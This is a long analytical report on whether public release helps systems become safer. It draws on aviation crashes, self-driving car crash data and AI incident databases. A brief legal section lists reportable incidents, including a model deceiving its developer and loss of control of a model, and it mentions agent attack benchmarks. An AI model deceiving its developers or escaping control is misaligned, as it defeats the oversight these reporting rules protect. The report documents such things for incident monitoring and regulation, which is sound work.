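In one type of accident, a crew flies a working plane into the ground without realising how close the ground is. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood when they could safely descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

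Two reforms followed. American regulators required large airliners to carry an existing device that sounds an alarm when a plane comes too close to the ground. In 1976, NASA began collecting reports of near misses from pilots and controllers. It removes the names and shares the lessons, and people who report an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty. Such a system could have helped TWA's pilots before their crash.

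The first alarms sensed only the ground directly below the plane, so they gave little warning of a steep mountain ahead. In 1995 an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali in Colombia about 12 seconds after its alarm sounded, and 159 people died. Newer systems compare the plane's position with a stored map of the terrain and can warn the crew much earlier. American regulators made them compulsory a few years later.

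According to Airbus' figures, the ten-year average rate for this type of crash fell by 94% over the past 20 years, from 0.12 to 0.007 fatal accidents per million flights. At the traffic levels of 2005 and 2025, that is a drop from nearly three fatal accidents a year to about one every four years. This is one of the clearest cases in which a repair reduced both the accident rate and the number of accidents.

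The alarms probably don't account for the whole fall. The share of flights with both terrain warnings and modern navigation computers rose from 68% to 99%, and Airbus puts the rate of these crashes 87% lower in third-generation jets than in second-generation ones. If the equipment reduced the risk by 87% throughout the period, its spread would have cut the overall rate by about 66%. The rest of the fall could come from better versions of the equipment or better training. It could also be luck, because these crashes are now very rare.

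The contribution of near-miss reporting is even harder to measure, because a report that prevents a crash leaves no accident to count. Madsen and colleagues found that airlines learned only from near misses with an obvious danger, which suggests that collecting reports isn't enough and that someone also has to recognise which ones matter.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A new version of a long-established aircraft can bring a new hazard. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

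On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off the software on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia. The crew regained control and landed safely, but their written report left out important symptoms. The next morning the same plane crashed with a different crew, killing all 189 people on board. American regulators reminded pilots of an emergency procedure and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX, and it didn't carry passengers in the United States again until the end of 2020.

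The MAX had made fewer than a million flights by then, so its rate was more than two fatal accidents per million flights, roughly the same as the first generation of jets. Airbus includes it in the third generation, which now averages 0.14. That average covers thousands of older planes, so it was a poor measure of the MAX's danger.

The second 737 MAX crash happened even though a near miss and a fatal accident had already pointed to the fault. After the first crash, regulators' own analysts estimated that an unrepaired fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Boeing might also have found the danger before selling the plane, by putting ordinary crews in a simulator and making the sensor fail. Once regulators acted, they could ground every MAX within days, and airlines could use other planes in the meantime.

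### Who died and who benefited

Most of the people who died in the first years of flight were pilots, many of whom had chosen a sport or job they knew to be dangerous. Others had less choice. The list in the New York Times, which separately counted four people killed on the ground, including a boy in England and a girl in France, also includes passengers. The airmail pilots called themselves a "suicide club", but they could lose their jobs for refusing to fly in fog.

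Other people received most of the benefits. Banks were the airmail's largest customers, because faster delivery of cheques saved them money. The Post Office also wanted to show investors that commercial aviation was possible, and private airlines later took over its routes. Passengers gained the most, but mainly decades later, when flying was safer partly because of lessons from earlier fatal crashes.

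The benefits have also spread unevenly between countries. Barnett and Reig Torra's risk figures imply that the countries with the worst records had about 14% of the world's boardings in 2018–22 but about 85% of the deaths. Their risk was falling about as fast as risk elsewhere, so the gap wasn't closing. Barnett points out that these countries could, in theory, catch up more quickly by applying lessons other countries have already learned.

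## Whether the learning needs public release: self-driving cars

Boeing might have found the MAX's fault in a simulator before anyone flew on the plane. The sixth premise is that such chances are rare, and that developers usually could not have learned the same things with less harm without release. Self-driving cars are a good test of this premise because their developers learn in three separate ways. They simulate traffic, they test cars on public roads with a trained employee ready to take over, and they carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

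Supervised driving falls between testing and release, since it puts other road users at some risk. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) compared crashes per mile in San Francisco and found that supervised self-driving cars crashed about as often as Uber's human drivers. They warn that their samples are too small for firm conclusions about safety. But if the result is right, developers can learn from supervised driving without causing many more crashes than ordinary drivers would have had over the same miles.

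### What a disengagement measures

Starting in 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its roads to report every disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the system gives up control because it has detected a failure, or when the test driver must immediately take over for safety. The California DMV warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that the reports are not designed for comparing companies, although a falling number of disengagements per mile looks like evidence of learning.

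One problem is that companies decide what to count. *Mutual Benefit* (2024), which argues for sharing self-driving data with the public, points out that California never defined "immediate" control or "safe operation". According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), some companies leave out takeovers they consider unnecessary, and a company can also change how readily its system hands over control. Test drivers also have a lot of discretion. DEKRA's *Many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving* describes research in which drivers started more than 80% of disengagements, because they felt uncomfortable or wanted to be careful. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will report more disengagements and probably have fewer crashes.

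Companies also choose where to drive. Suppose a test driver has to take over once every 10,000 miles in the suburbs and once every 500 miles downtown. In the first year the company does 10% of its driving downtown, and its cars average 2.9 disengagements per 10,000 miles. By the second year its engineers have halved the failure rate on every street, so the company does half its driving downtown. The average rises to 5.25 despite the improvement. A company that wants to learn quickly should drive where its car fails, but doing so will make its record look worse.

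The reports also leave out driving in simulation, on private test tracks and in other states, as well as any service that runs under a commercial permit. A company could therefore stop reporting disengagements once it began selling driverless rides. California dropped the requirement to report disengagements in April 2026. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies must instead report system failures, cars stuck in traffic lanes, hard braking during tests and total miles driven.

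### How many miles it takes to prove safety

Crashes are a better measure of safety than disengagements, but serious ones are so rare that a company has to drive an enormous distance to learn its own rate. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for RAND, worked out how far. The 275 million miles mentioned earlier follow from the rule of three and the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, but that figure assumes a fleet that never kills anyone. To show that a car with a failure rate λ is better than human drivers, whose rate is H, testers need to drive n miles:

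n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the car safer to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. The table gives the miles needed for three kinds of claim.

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if the cars have no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
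| The car's failure rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night would take about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Proving a smaller improvement, of 5% in the death rate, would take 215 billion miles. Proving that a car is 80% safer than human drivers would take far fewer, about 8 million miles for injuries and about 580 million for deaths. These last two figures come from an exact calculation with the same error rates, because the formula is unreliable when failures are very few.

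Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies can't prove self-driving cars are safe by test-driving them before release, and recommended simulation, tests of particular scenarios and pilot studies. They calculated how many miles it would take to prove safety, but engineers can find a particular fault in far fewer. The calculation therefore doesn't show that cars must learn on public roads, although it is sometimes used to argue that.

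California's new rules don't require statistical proof of safety. Makers of ordinary-sized cars must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying to run a commercial service, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Human drivers would have about 0.1 reported crashes over 50,000 miles, so a car with no crashes over that distance could still crash about 30 times as often as they do. The state also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe.

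### Waymo's record

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It had already learned a great deal by other means. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* reports that when the company passed a million driverless miles in January 2023, it was drawing on tens of millions of miles on public roads and tens of billions in simulation.

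The company combined the two by simulating what would have happened if a test driver had not taken over, so engineers could learn from collisions the driver had prevented. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) analyses both real and simulated collisions from 6.1 million automated miles around Phoenix. Chen and Shladover describe another Waymo study that reconstructed 72 fatal crashes near Phoenix and replaced the human drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every simulated crash or made it less severe, except when another vehicle hit it from behind. Waymo was testing its own software in its own simulator, so this was a prediction that still needed checking on the road.

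Driverless service provided that check. Waymo (2023) announced in December that its cars had 85% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers over 7.1 million driverless miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) lowered the figure to 80% in its final version. A later release, reported in *Waymo Spotlights Safety Record*, put it at 73%. Waymo (2026) reported 82% at 220 million miles, and the figure was unchanged in the latest release.

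| Data up to | Driverless miles | Fewer injury crashes per mile |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 7.1 million | 85%, revised to 80% |
| Mid-2024 | 22 million | 73% |
| March 2026 | 220 million | 82% |
| June 2026 | 271 million | 82% |

In the latest release, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is about 180 crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance. These counts include every crash in which someone was hurt, inside or outside the Waymo, regardless of fault. The reduction in crashes with serious injuries is larger, at 95%. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison, as Kalra and Paddock's figures would suggest.

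Whether this reduces total harm depends on what passengers would otherwise have done. Waymo argues that overall traffic would have to grow by more than 80% before crashes increased. A better test is the share of Waymo's miles, including those driven empty, that replace human driving. At the latest crash rates, injury crashes fall if that share is at least 18%. Most robotaxi passengers probably would have gone by car, so Waymo should easily exceed 18%, though passengers who switch from the bus lower the share.

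### Why the figure has hardly moved

Waymo's reported crash rate went from 0.6 to 0.67 per million miles as its mileage grew 38-fold. If driverless service were the main source of learning, the rate should have fallen. Under the power law for learning by use, with b at 0.3, it would have fallen by about two thirds.

The early figure is based on only about four crashes, so the true rate could have been anything from about 0.15 to 1.4 per million miles. Waymo's cars may therefore have become twice as safe or several times as dangerous without the published figures showing it. A two-thirds fall in the crash rate, however, is not consistent with those figures.

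The simplest explanation is that most of the learning came before the driverless service grew. Suppose Waymo had 30 million miles of road experience by then, and those miles were as useful as driverless ones. The same power law then predicts that its average rate would fall by only about a third, which the data can't rule out. Waymo also had tens of billions of simulated miles. These are surely less useful than real miles, but if they were equally useful, 271 million real miles would add only about 1% to its experience, and nobody should expect a visible fall.

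Waymo's published figures are averages over all its driverless miles so far, but a rough comparison of the last two releases suggests that its recent record is almost the same as the average. Between those releases, Waymo drove about 51 million miles and had about 27 injury crashes, 83% fewer than the roughly 161 expected from human drivers. This estimate assumes that the company didn't revise its earlier figures. Waymo doesn't publish separate results for each software version because dividing the miles would make each result less certain.

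Waymo may also have used its improvements to take on harder driving. Before the March 2026 figures, it had connected its San Francisco Bay Area service, begun driving to airports and driven enough miles in Atlanta for the figures to include the city. Waymo presents the steady result as a sign of robustness because safety held as conditions changed. If a company expands whenever its cars meet a fixed standard, its crash rate will stay flat however much it learns. The expansion could still be good for safety. At the latest rates, each additional million miles that replace human driving prevent about three injury crashes, whereas making the cars perfect would prevent only 0.67 per million miles they already drive.

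The human benchmark has changed too, from 2.80 injury crashes per million miles in the 2023 paper to 3.77 now. Waymo (2025) explains that its release of data up to July 2024 began counting injuries of unknown severity, which could only raise Waymo's own rate. The same release adjusted the human rate to reflect the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. Against the old benchmark, Waymo's latest rate would be 76% lower than the human rate instead of 82%. Some of the increase is probably fair, because driving downtown is more dangerous.

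The choice of benchmark also affects comparisons between cities. Waymo's injury rate varies only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate varies from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reported reduction is larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%) entirely because human drivers in San Francisco have a higher injury rate. The uncertainty is worse for minor crashes. Kusano and colleagues list two estimates of how often human drivers in San Francisco have a crash of any kind. One is 10.49 per million miles, and the other, from ride-hailing cars fitted with sensors, is 64.9.

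Other drivers may limit how far Waymo's crash rate can fall. Compared with the benchmark, its cars have had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions and 93% fewer with pedestrians, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which now make up nearly half of its injury crashes. In the first million miles, more than half of all contacts happened when a human driver hit a stationary Waymo. More practice might help the cars brake less abruptly, but it can't make the drivers behind them pay attention.

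Together, these explanations make it likely that Waymo's cars were already much safer than human drivers when the company began large-scale driverless service. This counts against the idea that the cars needed millions of passengers to become safe. Lessons from new cities and rare events may still have kept Waymo's crash rate from rising after release. Release also provided proof of the cars' safety because, as Kusano and colleagues note, a company can only predict its crash rate beforehand.

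### An outside check

Most of these comparisons come from Waymo employees. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* describes the problem that the company running the cars has both the best data on them and an interest in the result. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, published a separate study.

The researchers began with the crash reports that self-driving companies sent to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, from 2021 to 2024. They removed hundreds of duplicates, then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, happened with the automation switched off, or involved no real crash. Companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, whereas people fail to report about half of all crashes. The researchers therefore reviewed each of the remaining 736 crashes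 and judged that an ordinary driver would have called the police in only 22% of them.

Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymos, which had covered about 50 million miles. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), they had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. Injury crashes were 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. The result depends somewhat on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to include, but if they had wrongly excluded a third of Waymo's reportable crashes, the reduction would still have been about 52%.

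The differences between cities were large. Waymo had 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin it had 4% more, though from a small sample. In Waymo's own figures for injury crashes, San Francisco does better than Phoenix. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they count different crashes over different periods and Waymo's adjustment for busy districts raises the human rate. But an overall percentage doesn't show how much safer the cars are in a particular city.

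IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. The researchers also found 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and 10 involving Amazon's Zoox, but neither company had published its driverless mileage. Without mileage, Cruise's 50 crashes could mean a very low crash rate or a very high one. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types at every company that reports to NHTSA, but this comparison can't show how often any company's cars crash.

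### Uber and Cruise

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her, and Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking when Uber's software was driving, and the test driver was looking at a phone.

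Her death shows that learning without full release can also kill people. Supervised testing is safe only if the supervisor pays attention, and IIHS notes that the monotony of watching a machine drive reduces attention. But Uber could have found the most important faults off public roads, by pushing a dummy and a bicycle across a test track in the dark.

Cruise's driverless cars were carrying passengers in San Francisco when its worst crash happened. Accounts of its safety already differed widely. Cruise had announced that its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hailing drivers over their first million driverless miles. Chen and Shladover found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often than Uber's drivers, while Waymo's crashed less often. They also criticised Cruise's human benchmark of 64.9 crashes per million miles because it may have counted some crashes twice.

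In August 2023, days after state regulators let Cruise expand, its cars blocked emergency crews, froze at junctions and collided with a fire engine. Cruise agreed to halve its fleet. On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her 20 feet.

The California State Assembly reports claims that Cruise, when showing state officials its video of the crash, paused it before the dragging. Its first written report to NHTSA also left the dragging out, and the company later paid federal penalties over its reporting. California withdrew Cruise's driverless permits, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis, and the service never returned. People can't correct a fault they don't know about, so an operator that hides the worst part of a crash undermines the argument for learning from release.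 An engineer could have foreseen that someone might be under a car after a collision, but the exact sequence of events on October 2 would have been hard to imagine in advance.

A small test fleet can reveal a serious fault while doing much less harm. In October 2021 a car belonging to Pony.ai, another developer, hit a road divider and a sign in California less than 2.5 seconds after its driving software shut down. Investigators traced the shutdown to tiny rounding errors, which the software had incorrectly treated as evidence that the car was in the wrong place. Pony.ai corrected the code, and only three cars needed the repair.

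### School buses and power cuts

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, cameras on Austin's school buses recorded Waymos failing to stop. By late November, the school district had counted at least 19 violations since the start of the school year, including several after Waymo updated its software. In December, Waymo filed a recall with NHTSA that consisted of a software repair. The district reported more violations in the following weeks, and the NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026.

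No child was hit, so none of these incidents adds to Waymo's crash rate. They are the kind of near miss that is supposed to make release useful, but the district's cameras, not Waymo's own monitoring, provided the public count, and the first repairs didn't end the problem. A stopped school bus is also a familiar hazard. Every learner driver reads about it, and a company can rent a bus and park it on a test track. A test might miss some of the variation on real streets, such as a stop arm half hidden by another car, but Waymo could have discovered much of this with a trained driver on board.

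Other failures appear only in a large fleet. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymos stopped in the road. One test car at a dark junction would have caused a short queue, but hundreds of cars with the same software can block many junctions at once, including those that ambulances need. Waymo later updated the software. It could perhaps have simulated such a power cut beforehand, but only if someone had thought of the possibility.

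Self-driving cars also cause harm by blocking streets, which is not included in crash statistics. In January 2023, San Francisco's transport authority warned that self-driving cars were stopping in traffic for minutes to hours. It thought the reported cases were only a fraction of the total, because most happened late at night. The state learned of many of these stops only from social media and news reports.

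### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla has had far more public use to learn from than Waymo. Its customers have driven billions of miles with driver-assistance software that they must supervise. Yet Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in June 2025, about five years after Waymo's public launch in Phoenix, and at first kept an employee in each car to intervene. This suggests that the amount of public use is not what matters most in reaching driverless service. However, Tesla relies on cameras, whereas Waymo also uses laser sensors and radar, so the delay may have more to do with equipment than with how each company learned.

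There is little evidence on how safe Tesla's robotaxis are. The company reported crashes to NHTSA in the service's first months but withheld its descriptions of them from the public as confidential, so outsiders couldn't judge what had gone wrong. The IIHS data end in 2024, before the service began. Having an employee on board also makes the record harder to interpret, because it's difficult to separate what the software did from what the human did. Kusano and colleagues left supervised driving out of Waymo's figures for this reason.

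### Whether other companies learned

Nobody has shown that one self-driving company's failure made another company's cars safer. Researchers can check whether accidents fell at other airlines or mining companies after a disaster, but they can't do the same for robotaxis without mileage from Cruise, Zoox or Tesla. Waymo had a low crash rate before Cruise's collision, so it didn't need the lesson from that collision to be safer than human drivers.

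The record of stopped cars is discouraging. Cruise's cars were freezing at junctions in August 2023, and the city had complained about the problem before then. More than two years later, Waymos stopped across San Francisco during the power cut. The causes were different, so fixing one might not have prevented the other, but any developer that had studied the earlier problem would have had good reason to ask what could stop many cars at once.

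Regulators seem to have learned more. In 2023, California could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, so it had to persuade Cruise to reduce its fleet voluntarily. Since April 2026, it has been able to order a smaller fleet, shorter hours or a safety driver. Companies must also report when a car gets stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. The new rules require every company with a testing or commercial permit to report its total mileage. Researchers could eventually use this data to calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors in California and see whether those rates fall after another company's accident.

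## What records of AI incidents can and cannot show

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report their collisions and mileage, so researchers can calculate crash rates for that testing. For chatbots, image generators and most other AI products, outsiders don't know how many people were harmed or how much the products were used, so they depend on public collections of incidents, drawn mostly from the news. These collections are the best public evidence on the first premise, that people notice the harms of a released system and trace them to it. People clearly notice some of these harms, but nobody knows what share of them goes unnoticed.

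### Four collections

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide what to accept. According to the database's own history, it started with researchers opening promising links in the first three pages of Google results. The database held just over 750 incidents in 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), and 1,200 by October 2025.

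The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near harms. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. It is a near harm if a worker cuts the power to a dangerously swinging robot, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, because a built-in safeguard worked.

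OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and language models that sort AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. The page gives the number of incidents and hazards found each day as about 10 in one place and 30 in another. A third collection, AIAAIC, has human editors and also includes controversies.

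The newest, the Agent Incident Registry, covers AI agents, which act through tools such as email or a company's database. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) gathered 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, including security advisories and court records, and had 487 records after merging duplicates. Only 184 of these involve real harm, and most of the others are weaknesses that researchers found or demonstrated before anyone was hurt.

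The collections also treat later reports about the same incident differently. Suppose a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator opens an inquiry a month later. Editors at the AI Incident Database would attach news of the inquiry to the original incident. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) notes that the editors make these links by hand, and that this gets harder as reports multiply. The OECD's software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to appear as separate events, so a long scandal can look like several incidents.

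### Why a count can mislead

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that a count of incidents mixes three things together:

records = exposure × harm rate × share of harms recorded

The table follows an invented chatbot for three years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 30 million | 60 million |
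| Harms per 10,000 conversations | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total harms | 1,000 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Share recorded | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| Records | 20 | 60 | 30 |
| Records per million conversations | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

The chatbot's harm rate per conversation halved in the second year and didn't change in the third, while total harm rose throughout. Someone who saw only the records would think that the danger tripled and then halved. Dividing the records by the number of conversations would also mislead them. Records per conversation stayed level in the second year, despite the developer's improvements, and fell by three quarters in the third because journalists lost interest.

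Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that incidents in the AI Incident Database grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 passed the 2024 total. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, attributes part of the rise to closer press scrutiny. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, but that doesn't show that developers had learned to prevent them. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts news stories into 14 themes and finds that some themes' share of coverage grows over time while others' shrinks.

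Incident counts can also change because collectors change their methods. The OECD switched to language models in November 2024 and is still reclassifying older cases. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) took 346 incidents from AIAAIC for the 18 months to October 2024 and 1,688 for the next 20 months. Between the same periods, the number of new AI products in its data fell from 9,688 to 755. Changes that large probably reflect how the researchers gathered the data more than real changes in incidents and product releases.

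Even the share of records that involve harm depends on where the records come from. In the Agent Incident Registry, real harm occurred in 24% of the cases in which a generative AI agent acted. When Kumar and colleagues removed the ten websites that supplied the most cases, the figure rose to 40%. They warn against treating either number as the risk of using an agent.

### A method from public health

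Health agencies have a similar problem when an epidemic starts, because the number of confirmed cases depends on how many people get tested. Abraham and colleagues propose treating counts of AI incidents like these case counts. They estimate how many recent incidents haven't been reported yet, then divide the incident count by a measure of use and adjust for press attention. The result helps experts place each type of harm in one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated".

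They tested the method on self-driving cars because they could check the results against California's mandatory reports. From 2019 to early 2025, monthly counts in the AI Incident Database had a correlation of only 0.12 with the state's counts, so one explained less than 2% of the variation in the other. Phases based on the database matched phases based on the state's records in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The comparison is a little unfair to the database, which also included crashes in other states and Teslas that a human was supervising. But it suggests that news reports miss most of the monthly changes in incidents, even for a product that journalists follow closely.

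Incidents per mile seemed to fall while the raw count stayed level. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the number of incidents reflects growing use rather than growing danger. That may be right, but the fall was not statistically significant, since random variation would produce a trend at least that strong about a quarter of the time.

The researchers conclude that the calculations aren't enough without experts to interpret them. In their demonstration, they identified the main turning points, such as Cruise's arrival and exit, by reading the reports. To do so, they assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that the number of incidents depends mostly on mileage. That assumption is reasonable for working out when companies expanded, but it can't be used to test whether the cars became safer, because it already presumes that they rarely became more dangerous.

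Deepfakes, realistic fake images, video or audio of real people, are even harder to measure. Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers instead used the popularity of eight free deepfake programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They used Google searches to adjust for press attention. But a real increase in fraud would also make people search more, so the adjustment could remove some of the increase the researchers were trying to detect.

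They found that the risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. Under their standard rules, they would have labeled this period "endemic and mitigated", meaning that precautions were containing the harm. They chose "endemic and unmitigated" because they knew of no measure that had reduced the risk overall. Their reasoning is sensible, but it means the records alone didn't show whether anyone had learned to control deepfakes.

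### What 1,331 cases involving children add

A collection of incidents can show how people get hurt, but not how often. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) examines 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database.

After a pilot, two researchers separately coded each incident for one harm to the child, one wider harm to society and the failure most directly involved, then settled their differences. Their agreement was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers usually want at least 0.8 before drawing firm conclusions, so Jiao and colleagues call their findings about failures provisional.

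| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people deployed, designed or governed the product | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Technical failure of the model | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

The coders disagreed most about categories within the same row, such as whether a company had broken a rule or only a social norm. The row totals are therefore probably more reliable than the finer categories.

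Benchmarks usually test a model's answers one at a time. Jiao and colleagues describe three cases that such tests would probably miss. A 14-year-old killed himself after months of conversations with a companion chatbot. A conversation can become harmful over weeks even if no single reply breaks a rule. In Almendralejo, Spain, pupils used an app to make fake nude pictures of classmates who had never used it. At a school near Baltimore, a weapons detector mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun. The error was ordinary, but armed police handcuffed the student because nobody was required to check the alert first.

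The title overstates the evidence, because the researchers didn't benchmark the products involved. Some of the failures they attribute to deployment could also have appeared in a better test. For example, Snapchat's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and a tester could have opened such an account before release.

The agent registry contains 92 failures in which no attacker was involved, and 87 of them did real harm. Kumar and colleagues found that all 1,054 test cases in InjecAgent, a popular security benchmark, involve an attacker. Its designers meant it to test attacks, so a good score doesn't show whether a company's agent might delete a customer's files by mistake.

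### From collecting to preventing

A record helps the next user only if someone works out what went wrong and changes something. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) stress in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that collecting incidents doesn't by itself reduce risk. An investigator may need to know what the user typed, which tools the system could use and what the company had changed since release. News stories rarely include these details. Companies may have them, but storing more conversations creates privacy risks.

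Conflicting definitions make it harder to combine what different organisations know. The AI Incident Database can record a near miss as an incident, while the OECD would classify it only as a "hazard". There is also no agreed way to count one fault that affects thousands of people through many different apps, which could be one incident or thousands. Sidhu and colleagues also find that AI, unlike other high-risk industries, has no widely used system for collecting reports of near misses.

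Tang and colleagues built a tool that searches AIAAIC's incident records for cases relevant to a planned product, to warn its designers of similar risks. A language model picked the tool's suggestions over a simpler system's 86% of the time, and the 21 people who tried the tool considered a wider range of risks. These results are encouraging, but the study didn't test whether products designed with the tool hurt fewer people.

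### What the law requires companies to report

Legal duties could reveal incidents that journalists never hear about, but only some were in force by December 2026. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or theft or alteration of them, that leads to death or injury
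- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition but takes effect in January 2027. An earlier version of the act tied its definition of an incident to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

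In the EU, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. The AI Act will also require providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days, a death within 10 days and other serious incidents within 15 days. However, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, which in effect delays this reporting too.

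These laws would add the most information about incidents the press is least likely to learn of. For example, the developer may be the only one who knows that a model deceived it, and California's rule covers such a case even if no one has been hurt. The laws would add much less about everyday harm. Probably none of the three cases involving children would meet California's definition. The EU's definition includes deaths and violations of fundamental rights, so it could cover more of them, but a company can report a death only if it learns of it and sees the connection to its system. Researchers would also still need to know how much people use each system to calculate a rate.

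### Harms that leave no record

Some harms stay out of the databases because they never become a distinct event. The AI Incident Database classifies a study as an "issue" rather than an incident if it finds a general pattern but no identifiable cases. Suppose an insurer's software wrongly rejects 3% of claims instead of 2%. Thousands of customers could lose money, and none of them could tell that the software was the reason. Doctors had the same difficulty with rofecoxib, because the heart attacks it caused looked like any others.

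Slow harms are also easy to miss. Jiao and colleagues warn that growing dependence on a chatbot or gradual persuasion happens in private and seldom produces a single event to report. Their coding scheme had categories for anxiety and desensitisation, but they assigned no incident to either. AI has probably still made some children anxious. Each case could be coded for only one harm to the child, so some anxiety may have been recorded under other labels.

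Atherton and McGregor expect the database to under-represent harm inside private organisations, harm to marginalised groups and harm that looks like routine administration. They also expect it to over-represent rich countries, famous companies and stories in English. If a firm's internal AI tool corrupts its accounts and the staff quietly repair them, other firms won't learn from the incident, though the firm itself may.

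Even when a harm is recorded, the record may not identify its source. Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. The victim of a deepfake scam can often name the website that showed the video but not the program that made it, so the developer who could change that program may never hear about the scam.

Researchers can find some of these missing harms by sampling use instead of waiting for reports. Mengesha and colleagues roughly estimated from usage data that chatbots failed 4 million times in conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2025. That is more than 3,000 times the number of incidents of every kind that the AI Incident Database had collected by October 2025.

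## What AI developers changed after failures and what happened next

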